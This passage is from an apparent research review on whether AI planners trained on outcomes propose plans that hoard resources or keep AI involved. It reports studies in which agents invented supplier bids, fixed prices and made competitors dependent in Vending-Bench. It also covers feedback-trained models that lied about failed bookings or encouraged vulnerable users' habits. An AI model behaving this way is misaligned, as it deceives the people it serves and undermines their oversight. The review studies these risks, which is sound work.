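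Flagged behaviour was more common on long tasks, at 8.7% when an agent took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% when it took five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues treat the number of turns as a sign of difficulty, but an agent that issues more commands also has more chances to do something unnecessary.

The researchers planned to compare what an agent acquired with what it needed, but they mostly reported how often agents took more than they needed, not how much more. They also tuned the judge to ignore unneeded use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. That is reasonable for a study of unusual behaviour, but a similar rule would hide most oversized reserves, because holding a reserve is standard practice for charities.

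Both benchmarks score actions, and neither compares training methods. But their results suggest that blatant overreach was uncommon in the agents tested, at least on jobs that took minutes or hours of simulated work.

### A simulated year in business

Results from longer simulations are less reassuring. In Vending-Bench, run by the company Andon Labs, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had used deceptive and power-seeking tactics to win. Opus 4.8 mostly avoided these tactics, though it still took part in some price-fixing, and it made less money.

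Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Claude Opus 5 then reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The technology site TechFeed adds that Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

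A dependent competitor is much like a charity that cannot stop using its planner's software. But the agents in the simulation carried out their own schemes, so this too is a test of actions rather than proposed plans.

The cash cannot count as excess here, because the final balance is the score. Researchers would instead need to measure control over competitors, by running the same business with and without the wholesale scheme to see how much of the profit depended on it.

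The instructions may also have encouraged ruthlessness. A prompt quoted in *Andon Labs*, a summary of the Mythos Preview tests, included a threat to shut down all but the most profitable agents after a year. We also can't attribute the differences between models to outcome training, since each release differs from the last in many ways. The model that used the fewest ruthless tactics earned less, but one model is only weak evidence of a link.

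By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, and TechFeed notes that Anthropic measured a lower rate of deception than in its other recent models. Both findings could hold if a model behaves well in ordinary audits but badly when it competes for money over a simulated year. For someone choosing a planner, the simulated year is closer to the intended use, although a charity would not be trying to put rivals out of business.

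### Measuring control without a goal

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, take a more general approach. Empowerment is a measure of how strongly an agent's actions influence its future situation. For an action a taken in state s, and a state s* some time later, it is the average of

log [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ]

The numerator is the probability of the later state when we know the starting state and the action, and the denominator is its probability when we know only the starting state. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two doors. Its choice carries one bit of information about where it will end up if the doors lead to different rooms, and none if they lead to the same room. The POWER measure in the theorems averages how well an agent could do over many goals, while this measure depends on what the agent actually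 does.

There are too many possible web pages to count every state, so the researchers trained networks to estimate the ratio from recorded runs. In one experiment, agents had to find a password on a hidden page before they could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when agents entered valid login details and −0.09 bits when they entered invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative on average, so the negative value comes from estimation error. The method picked out the moment when an agent gained access, even though nobody had labelled such moments in advance.

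The empowerment estimate did not distinguish needed access from excess access. Logging in was necessary for the shop tasks, so the resulting rise in empowerment was what the user wanted. High empowerment can also come from useless activity. On tasks set in a copy of Reddit, one model strayed to outside websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment although it performed poorly.

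Empowerment could in principle serve as r(p) in the definition of excess. A researcher could estimate how much control the planner's software would have under the charity's plan, then repeat the estimate with a paper appointment book in place of the software. But Song and colleagues estimate empowerment from many recorded runs of an agent, so someone would first have to simulate any plan that nobody has carried out.

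### No measurement of excess in proposed plans

No study appears to have measured excess in the plans an AI offers a person. Each of the tests above lacks something needed to measure it.

| Test | What it scores | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| InstrumentalEval, as used by Alparslan and colleagues and Hoscilowicz | Words | Amounts of resources, and any estimate of success |
| MACHIAVELLI, as used by Mujtaba and colleagues | Actions | Plans, and goals other than the game score |
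| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Actions | Amounts, and overreach by permitted means |
| Azarm and colleagues | Actions | How far an agent exceeded the minimum |
| Vending-Bench | Actions | The same business run without the scheme |
| Song and colleagues | Actions | A way to separate needed control from surplus |

Some studies ask models to choose between AI and human options, but they measure models' preference for AI involvement rather than how much AI involvement a plan needs.

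The gap may be partly due to the work involved. To find the excess in the accumulating plan, a researcher would write versions with smaller reserves, simulate each one many times and compare how often ten clinics open. If the plans succeed about 60% of the time, estimating the difference between two of them with a standard error of one percentage point takes roughly 4,800 runs of each. A much less precise estimate would be of little use with a tolerance of two points. The simulator would also have to model landlords, permits and late deliveries realistically, since a reserve will look useless if nothing goes wrong.

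## Plans that keep the AI involved

The charity's plan could keep AI involved in three ways. It could recommend AI in general, for example by telling the charity to buy AI appointment software from any company. It could give this planner a continuing role, such as reviewing each stage. Or it could make the charity dependent on this planner by keeping the appointment records in a format only the planner's software can read.

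Any of these can occur without the others. A planner could recommend another company's AI and have no further role in the clinics. It could also review every stage without creating dependence, if the charity's staff keep their own records and know how to take over. So a model's habit of recommending AI is weak evidence of whether it will give itself a role in a plan.

### Why success can favour a continuing role

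If a plan returns decisions to the AI planner along the way, the planner can respond to surprises. Suppose the clinic programme has five stages, each with an independent 20% chance of a surprise that ends the programme unless somebody changes the plan. A fixed plan succeeds only if no such surprise occurs, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Now suppose the charity consults the planner at every stage, and the planner saves the programme from three in four surprises. The chance that a stage ends the programme falls from 20% to 5%, and the chance of success rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

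These invented figures illustrate how large the advantage can be. Consultation is worth 44 percentage points here, compared with ten for the reserve fund. With a drift penalty of β = 0.05, the training formula multiplies the odds of a plan with consultation by about 7,500, so almost every plan would include it. A planner with low self-preservation scores could still learn to propose such plans.

The planner's role is excessive only if people could have replanned about as well. The table shows how many of the five reviews the planner must do if the charity's programme director does the rest, with a tolerance of two percentage points.

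| Surprises the director could rescue | Success if the director does every review | Reviews the planner has to do | Excess if the planner does all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 5 | 0 |
| Half | 59% | 5 | 0 |
| Two in three | 71% | 4 | 1 |
| Three in four | 77% | 0 | 5 |

The excess rises from one review to five when the director becomes only slightly better at rescuing the programme. So we need to know a lot about the people a planner would replace before we can say whether it has given itself too large a role.

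The training simulator may model those people inaccurately. If its simulated staff follow each plan exactly, only the planner can respond to a surprise, and consulting the planner will appear to be worth 44 points even if a real director would have responded just as well. The planner could then learn to give itself too large a role, even though the reward counts the clinics correctly.

Rewarding long-term success can also favour plans that make the charity depend on the planner, though in fewer circumstances. Suppose the director cannot replan, and there is a 30% chance that the charity drops the planner after the second stage. If it does, the chance of success is 46%, which lowers the average from 77% to 68%. A plan that makes the planner impossible to drop avoids this nine-point loss. That advantage disappears if the director can replan as well as the planner can, or if the simulated charity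 never drops the planner.

Rewarding success favours general recommendations of AI only on tasks where AI outperforms the alternatives, or where such recommendations happened to accompany success in training.

### How often models recommend AI

Of the ways a plan can keep AI involved, researchers have best measured general recommendations of AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) put 100 questions to 11 models. The questions asked for the top five investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas, and none mentioned AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, with an average position of 1.23 when it appeared.

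There is no correct list to compare these with. AI may really have been one of the five best sectors for investment in 2026. The wording probably mattered too. Every question asked for the top, best or most promising current options, and concurrent work that the researchers cite found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

Their salary experiment does have a baseline, because the models estimated salaries for real jobs from American labour records. The researchers swapped AI and non-AI job titles while keeping the other details of each job fixed, and an AI title raised the estimates by about 10%. On the researchers' figures, the matched AI jobs paid only about 2.7% more, so most of the increase had no basis in the records. But the swap replaced whole titles, so some of the effect may come from other words in them.

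A planner with this bias might overestimate what the charity would gain from AI software. But the study compared only finished models, so it cannot show whether outcome training caused the bias. It also did not have the models write plans in which either an AI or a person could do the same job.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested something closer to that choice. In 2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on various tasks. Every model gave the human a higher average rating, by between 5 and 31 points out of 100. The models rated an "LLM agent" even lower than a plain algorithm.

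The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions each from the human and the algorithm, and asked them to bet on one. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Most models leaned toward the algorithm, and several often bet on it even when the human had the better record. The researchers repeated the work with newer models in January 2026. The ratings were then close to neutral on average, though the algorithm came out ahead more often than before. The bets mostly followed the record but still leaned slightly toward the algorithm. A planner's preference for AI may therefore depend on how the charity asks the question and which year's model it uses.

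### A taste for AI writing

Models also tend to prefer AI-written text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (*AI-AI Bias*, 2024; journal version 2025) had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the AI-written product descriptions far more often than human judges did.

This could come from a general preference for AI writing or from each model's preference for its own. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to separate the two. The same five models had written descriptions and chosen between them. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. But on average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the quality of the text and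 the model's general leanings would predict. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure may be zero. The study would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points.

If the charity's planner later helps to choose suppliers, a bid written by an AI may have an unfair advantage. A preference for AI-written prose would not show that the planner favours itself or has a preference about who runs the appointments.

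Models favour their own product when asked to recommend one. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%. The preference did not extend to all of a developer's products, as Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

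### Training text and the assistant's identity

These preferences may arise without a reward for success. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models learn from public writing to associate AI with growth, that developers strengthen this association by telling each model it is an AI assistant, and that preference training then favours ambitious answers.

An earlier version of their study offers some support for the part about training text. The researchers compared how 12 open models internally represent the names of academic fields and phrases such as "the leading academic discipline". On average, artificial intelligence was the field closest to the positive phrases, but it was also the closest to neutral phrases and to negative ones such as "the most disappointing academic discipline". This closeness seems to reflect AI's prominence more than approval of it. If AI appears wherever a model's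 training text covers fields of study, it may simply be what comes up first.

The identity has a different origin. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted phrases in which an AI describes itself. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens used for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The phrase is thousands of times more common in the material developers later use to turn the model into an assistant.

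Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether a model's preferences depend on which model it is told it is. When used through the API, GPT-4o had no reliable information about which model it was, and it showed no preference for its own name in a word-association task. It matched "GPT" with positive words when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, and it favoured Gemini when they told it that it was Gemini.

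The effect carried over to advice. In one experiment, a supposed hospital representative asked how safe a medical chatbot was, and GPT-4o answered on a seven-point scale:

| What the researchers told GPT-4o | Rating of a GPT-powered chatbot | Rating of a Gemini-powered chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| That it was ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| That it was Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

Across this and similar experiments, the models rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher in 20 of 24 tests. Telling them to be neutral made little difference. The gaps were small, usually under a quarter of a point, but could determine the choice between two otherwise equal suppliers.

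One line of instructions can reverse the preference, so outcome training can't fully explain it. The charity could run the same check by telling the planner that another company made it, then asking for the plan again. If the planner now recommends that company's software instead, the recommendation depended on the planner's assumed identity. But all these comparisons were between one AI and another, so they don't show that an assumed identity makes a model prefer AI to people.

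Parikh also tested which stage of training changes recommendations, using three sets of open models whose developers had saved a copy after each stage. The test covered 26 kinds of product, from browsers to running shoes, for which models usually name one brand but recommend another. Supervised training left the recommendations roughly unchanged. Preference training then moved them toward the brand that models generally recommend, by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three sets. The final stage of reinforcement learning left them unchanged.

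The preference data contained almost no comparisons of brands. Parikh suspects that the shift comes from the models that judged which answers were better. In the one set with a single judge, recommendations moved 8 points toward that judge's favourites. But when the smallest OLMo model wrote its answers freely, its choices shifted during reinforcement learning instead. This evidence is indirect, since nearly all the products have nothing to do with AI. Still, it shows that a model's recommendations can shift substantially without any reward for how they turn out.

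### When approval or continued use is the reward

A developer can also reward involvement directly. Suppose the company behind the planner adds 0.01 to the reward each time the charity comes back for a review. A plan with twelve reviews earns an extra 0.12, even if the reviews don't help the clinics. At β = 0.05, that multiplies the odds of such plans by about 11, raising their share from 20% to 73%.

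The best experiment on this kind of training rewarded the model for user approval rather than return visits. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users rated the model poorly when it admitted the error, and it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

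In another setting, users talked to the model about problems such as gambling or smoking, and some gave better ratings when it encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background notes and encouraged their habits, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often showed few problems on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

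The researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about success and began talking users out of the trip. If a charity rates its plans on the day it receives them, its planner might similarly learn to leave out a permit problem that no one will discover until month ten.

The researchers did not measure dependence or test real users in these experiments. By design, the background notes for the vulnerable users often described them as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot. The model learned to exploit this existing reliance, and we don't know whether the training would have created more. Rewarding conversations of up to ten steps did not significantly increase the harm compared with one or two steps. The researchers attributed this to unstable training, so the result is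 weak evidence about a planner whose reward builds up over three years.

### Retention and support for human agency

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is one of two benchmarks that test finished models for behaviour that could make people rely on them. In it, 14 models answered 660 prompts written to provoke manipulative behaviour. The benchmark recorded "user retention" in 77% of the relevant conversations, with models ranging from 41% to 97%. A response counts as user retention if the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, for example by answering as if it were human. This is not a direct measure of dependence, and it would not detect a planner that made the charity unable to stop using the AI but never tried to befriend anyone.

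Kran and colleagues also found that models favoured their own developer or its products in 29% of the conversations that tested for this. The rate was 64% for GPT-4 and 1% for Mistral 7B. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, measured six kinds of behaviour that help people stay in charge of their own decisions. The latest version covers 25 models, the newest of which include GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each kind has 500 tests, and another model marks the answers. Three of them bear on the charity's problem:

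| Behaviour | What the user asks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage learning | Guidance toward an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Defer important decisions | A decision on a major life choice | 39.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A personal or professional relationship with the AI | 33.0% |

The learning test comes closest to measuring dependence. A model loses seven of ten points if it gives the full answer after the user asked it not to. A planner that behaved this way would hand the director a revised plan at every review and never explain how to revise one. In the boundaries test, a model scores badly if it agrees to be, for example, the user's financial adviser. This resembles accepting a continuing role, but the user proposes the role in this test, and the worry about planners is that they will propose it themselves.

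Scores on boundaries fell sharply between generations of Anthropic's models, from between 89% and 94% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have an incentive to stop building models that refuse close relationships, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training methods. They found no consistent link between a model's support for human agency and either its ability or its training to follow instructions. On important decisions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48.8% and its chat model GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. If training for reasoning made models take over people's decisions, we would expect o3 to score lower than GPT-4.1. However, the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show the effect of reasoning training.

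Every test in the benchmark is a single exchange, so the benchmark can't measure dependence, which builds up over months as staff forget how to do a task or never learn it. The researchers also warn that a higher score is not always better. For example, a director with a landlord on the phone may reasonably want just the answer, without being taught how to work it out.

### Which form has evidence behind it

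There is solid evidence only that models tend to recommend AI in general, all of it from fully trained models. This tendency most likely comes from the training text, the assistant's identity and preference training. No experiment connects it to a reward for long-term success.

The case for expecting a continuing role rests on the argument about surprises. That argument is good wherever plans run into surprises that people handle badly, but nobody has measured whether outcome-trained planners schedule more reviews for themselves than other planners do. There is even less direct evidence about dependence. Training on approval has produced deception and manipulation in simulations, and a reward for continued use would directly favour dependence, but none of these studies trained a model with such a reward and then checked whether its users could still manage without the model.

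A fairly cheap experiment could test why planners give themselves a continuing role. Researchers would train three copies of one model, one on clinic outcomes, one on overseers' approval and one on return visits. They would then ask each copy for plans under two descriptions of the charity, one in which the director has rescued many programmes like this and one in which nobody on the staff has run one before. A planner that includes itself because the goal requires it should propose far fewer reviews for the experienced director. If the copy trained on outcomes proposes as many for both, it has learned to include itself out of habit. If only the copy trained on return visits does so, the reward for use is the cause.

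## What choosing by the stated goal does to features nobody looks for

After training, the charity makes a second selection when it is given several plans and picks the one most likely to open ten clinics on time. This choice can make reserves more common in the plans it carries out, even if the charity has no opinion about reserves and never checks for them.

### Four plans on a menu

Suppose each menu has four plans, the planner writes each one independently, and 20% of its plans accumulate. As before, accumulating plans have a 60% chance of success and lean plans 50%. The charity then picks a lean plan only if all four are lean, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. It picks an accumulating plan the other 59% of the time, almost three times as often as the planner writes one. That share rises to 83% with eight plans per menu and 97% with sixteen.

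Picking the top plan raises the charity's average chance of success to about 56%, compared with 52% if it picked at random. But this method ignores how far ahead the top plan is. If the menu includes the plan with $4 million and a 60% chance and the plan with $3 million and a 59% chance, the charity chooses the larger reserve over the smaller one for a single percentage point. Outcome training had a weaker effect in the earlier calculation, where a one-point gap raised the larger reserve's share only from 50% to 62%.

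The charity has to work from forecasts, and random errors in them weaken the effect. If each forecast is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of ten points, the $4 million plan looks better than the $3 million plan only 53% of the time. The charity then picks an accumulating plan from a set of four plans about 38% of the time instead of 59%. Errors that are always in the same direction are worse, because a forecaster who overrates reserves will lead the charity to accumulating plans even if reserves do nothing for the clinics.

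### Features that raise the score, leave it alone or lower it

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general formula for picking the best of N. Let g be 1 if a plan has some feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of the planner's plans that score no higher than this one. If no two plans tie, then

share among chosen plans − share among all plans = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

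The covariance is positive if plans with the feature tend to rank high, zero if the feature is unrelated to rank, and negative if such plans tend to rank low. For a feature in 20% of plans and menus of four, the clearest examples are:

| How the feature relates to the visible score | Share among chosen plans |
|---|---|
| Plans with it always score higher | 59% |
| It is unrelated to the score | 20% |
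| Plans with it always score lower | 0.2% |

The middle row applies to habits such as adding a useless reserve that delays nothing. Choosing by success makes such a habit neither more nor less common, so the charity's chosen plans include the reserve as often as training led the planner to propose it. Choosing by success filters out a habit only if it results in fewer clinics.

A useless feature can still spread if it accompanies a useful one. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, the philosopher of biology Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait, where the trait itself causes the success, from selection *of* a trait, where those that have it do better on average, whether or not the trait is the cause. Sober's example is a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles are red and the others are not, only red marbles get through, though the toy sorts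 by shape. Scheduling software that appears in every plan with a reserve and in no others spreads with the reserve, as it does in training, and here reaches 59% of the chosen plans.

A feature that lowers the score on average can also become more common among the chosen plans if a few of the plans that have it are outstanding. Suppose that one accumulating plan in ten succeeds 80% of the time and the rest succeed 40% of the time. Accumulating plans then average 44%, compared with 50% for lean plans. With menus of four, the charity picks an accumulating plan about 8% of the time, well below their starting share of 20%. With menus of sixteen, it picks one about 28% of the time, because a longer menu is more likely to include an outstanding plan.

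Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistake. They scored answers with reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people would prefer. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, these models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the mistake than to answers that corrected it. The researchers then had an ordinary chat model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the scores favoured it and fell on the others.

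### What the menu leaves out

A charity that did care about reserves could pick a lean plan if the menu included one. The next table uses the planner's share of accumulating plans before outcome training and its shares after training with a stronger and a weaker drift penalty.

| Planner's accumulating plans | Menus with at least one lean plan | Accumulating plan chosen, going by success alone |
|---|---|---|
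| 20% | 99.8% | 59% |
| 65% | 82% | 98% |
| 97% (97.4% before rounding) | 10% | Over 99.9% |

In the last row, nine in ten menus contain only accumulating plans, so even a charity determined to avoid them usually can't. It would need to see 87 plans to have a 90% chance of finding a lean one. Reading the plans more carefully doesn't remove this limit on the protection that human choice provides.

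These figures assume that the planner is equally likely to accumulate for every goal. Suppose instead that it accumulates in every plan for 20% of goals and in none for the rest. Overall, 20% of plans still accumulate, and choosing by the stated goal no longer increases that share. But one menu in five now has no lean plan, compared with about one in 600 before.

We don't know how varied a real menu would be. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions. One model's answers to the same question typically averaged above 0.8 on a similarity measure, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. However, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, because any two answers to one question have a lot in common. It also found that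 changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The charity could therefore ask for four plans that differ as much as possible, without knowing which feature to worry about.

### A model built to tie a bias to quality

The closest experiment to the charity's choice concerns chat answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", while the other left the word out and told the user to do something harmful. Mentioning "AI" didn't make an answer good, but it was a reliable sign of a good answer in this model's output.

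GPT-4.1 ranked sets of four answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model was trained on those rankings. When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the share containing "AI" rose from 20% to 60%. Yet when GPT-4.1 compared pairs of otherwise similar answers, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

The bias spread in two ways. The reward model learned to favor the word itself, scoring the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar pairs. But four outside reward models, which had not learned from these rankings and mostly scored the version without the word higher, also picked more "AI" answers as the number of answers to choose from grew. The difference in quality outweighed the lower score they gave the word. Similarly, a charity could mark accumulating plans down by five percentage points and still pick one 59% of the time, because those plans would remain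 five points ahead.

Hahm and colleagues also asked 20 people to choose the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts each. In 36% of the usable cases, the best answer contained the bias and the worst did not, and the reverse happened in 1%. In most of the remaining cases, neither answer was biased.

They repeated the procedure with other biases, including three from the literature on instrumental convergence. All of them became more common when a reward model picked from more answers. The table shows how often AI judges found each bias in only the top-ranked or only the bottom-ranked of four answers.

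| Feature | Only the top answer had it | Only the bottom answer had it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | 31.8% | 0.1% |
| Resource acquisition | 43.4% | 1.5% |
| Cognitive enhancement | 42.3% | 0.2% |

The labels sound more alarming than the behaviour. "Resource acquisition" meant asking the user for more information, data or resources to improve the conversation, and "cognitive enhancement" meant asking for feedback or for the user's approach to the problem, both of which good advisers do. The behaviour labelled "self-preservation" was closer to the worry about planners, because the model stressed its own usefulness and what people would lose by turning it off.

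A control experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers made the "AI" answers only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 still raised the share of "AI" answers from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the share did not rise.

The main limitation is that the researchers built the correlation in. In the main experiment they made it extreme by having the unbiased answers recommend harmful actions, so hardly anyone would choose them. The version with slightly better answers is a fairer comparison for a reserve that adds ten percentage points. AI did most of the judging, and people's choice of the best answer matched GPT-4.1's 54% of the time. The outputs were chat answers of a few sentences, which are much easier to compare than three-year plans.

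Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such correlations arise in ordinary training. In two small models without a built-in link, choosing the best of 16 answers instead of the best of 4 slightly lowered the share of chosen answers containing "AI", from 15.6% to 13.4% in one and from 17.6% to 14.8% in the other. So the charity's risk depends on whether plans with reserves or AI involvement score higher, which nobody has measured.

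### Correlations nobody built in

Such links do occur without anyone's help. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two language models write pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between the messages in each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the majority's choices. The readers saw only the messages, so they couldn't check a pitch against the product description.

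After training, bad behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of two models and five kinds of behaviour. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0% for the model Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 6.6% for the model Llama, which was the one decrease. Some of the increases are too small to mean much. Qwen's misleading pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 to 15 in 1,024, while its success with readers barely changed. Still, readers had not asked for any of these behaviours, and the formula allows for both increases and decreases.

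Animal breeding is an older case with higher stakes. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* describes an earlier study of hens that breeders had selected for productivity for over 20 years. Egg production rose significantly, but deaths linked to aggression and related behaviour rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, and that they lay more partly at their neighbours' expense. Breeding from them can therefore reduce the total number of eggs. A clinic plan could likewise score well by hiring nurses away from hospitals the charity doesn't count.

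Companies also choose between AI models by visible scores. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in most automated tests and in small user trials, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable results instead, and began withdrawing the update four days after the release started. A new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed to the sycophancy, so the choice of model was only part of the cause.

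Checking for one feature may just shift the problem to another. Longer answers are over-represented among those people prefer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how training turns that slight skew into much longer answers. It argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated features, correcting for one redirects the training pressure to the others. A charity that starts rejecting plans with reserve funds might choose plans with more building options instead.

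### When choices become training data

The effects so far come from a single choice, but they compound if the developer trains the next planner on customers' choices. Suppose each new planner proposes accumulating plans at the rate customers chose them from the previous planner's menus of four. The share of accumulating plans then rises from 20% to 59% after one round and to 97% after two. Two rounds of people picking the most promising plan would have the same effect as outcome training with the weaker drift penalty, without anyone waiting to see whether a clinic opened.

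Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of loop mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, allowing for people's tastes to shift as they get used to the model's output. If developers train only on outputs that users picked, initial biases grow until one kind of output dominates. If they add enough data from outside the loop, the system instead settles at the same mix wherever it started. In the clinic example, if half the training plans always came from a fixed collection in which 20% accumulate, the accumulating share would level off at about 58.5%. That is nearly three times the original share, but most menus would still include a lean plan.

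## Whether people notice these features in a plan they read

If the charity's director notices a needless reserve in a plan, they can remove it or pick another plan. If nobody notices, choosing plans by their success can make such reserves more common, as the previous section showed. Researchers do not appear to have given people an AI's plan and asked whether it gathers too much money, keeps too many options open or gives AI too large a role. The closest experiments used manipulative chatbot replies or plans that contained errors.

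### Four ways to miss a feature

These features can look like ordinary prudence. In the earlier example of option-keeping, the plan advises the charity to make no binding promise to any district and to keep the clinic money in a general fund. If the plan adds that this is only until the charity has inspected every site, it reads like something a careful manager might write.

A feature can also emerge from several steps that each look ordinary. In month two, the clinics start booking patients through the planner's software. In month six, they stop keeping a paper appointment book, to save entering everything twice. In month eleven, they start storing test results in the same system. Each step saves work, but by the end of the year the charity depends on the software. Similarly, a $1 million surplus might consist of a $100,000 contingency in each of ten clinic budgets.

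Some tendencies are visible only across many plans. In the earlier calculation, the planner accumulated first in 20% of its plans before outcome training and in 97% after heavy training. If a director reads one plan that accumulates first, either version could have written it. A developer who compared several hundred plans would see the difference, but a charity with one programme may read only four plans.

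Finally, a feature may be excessive only in comparison with a leaner plan that the reader never sees. The $4 million reserve is $1 million too large only because a plan with $3 million does almost as well. If the planner doesn't offer that plan, the director cannot detect the surplus from the text of the larger one, even by reading it carefully.

### Flawed plans that look sound

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work through six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight, with an assistant built on the language model GPT-3.5. For each task, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three had a flaw. About half the participants could edit the plans. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

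Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and the group. The published figures imply an average of about 87%, roughly the same as for the correct plans. On these six tasks, people's trust therefore barely depended on whether the plan was sound.

Some of this trust was reasonable. The researchers counted a plan for paying off a credit card as flawed, but when the assistant carried it out without help, the outcome was correct 78% of the time. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust. It put two transactions in one step, although the researchers had explained in a tutorial that the assistant could perform only one action per step. The plan never worked without edits, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

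Letting people edit the plans raised the share of correct outcomes on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it lowered the quality of the three correct plans from the top score of 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Participants with more experience of language models trusted the assistant more but were not noticeably better at judging its plans.

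People deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. Their willingness to cut is encouraging for the charity, since removing an excess usually means cutting something. But their edits also damaged the correct plans, which suggests that people often changed things that were better left alone.

People do better when they can check every line against a few simple rules. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, gave 30 people plans for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. Half the plans from the language model GPT-4o were wrong. Participants judged 76% of its plans correctly, whereas they would have scored 50% by accepting every plan.

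In another part of the study, participants picked a step and the model rewrote the plan from there. They then judged 69% of the plans correctly, and their average trust in the planner was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85. Neither the difference in accuracy nor the difference in trust is statistically significant. If the pattern is real, asking the planner for a revision could make the charity more confident in a plan without making it better at judging one. Participants who received explanations judged 88% correctly, but each explanation began by telling them whether the plan was right, so this figure shows little about how well they could judge plans on their own.

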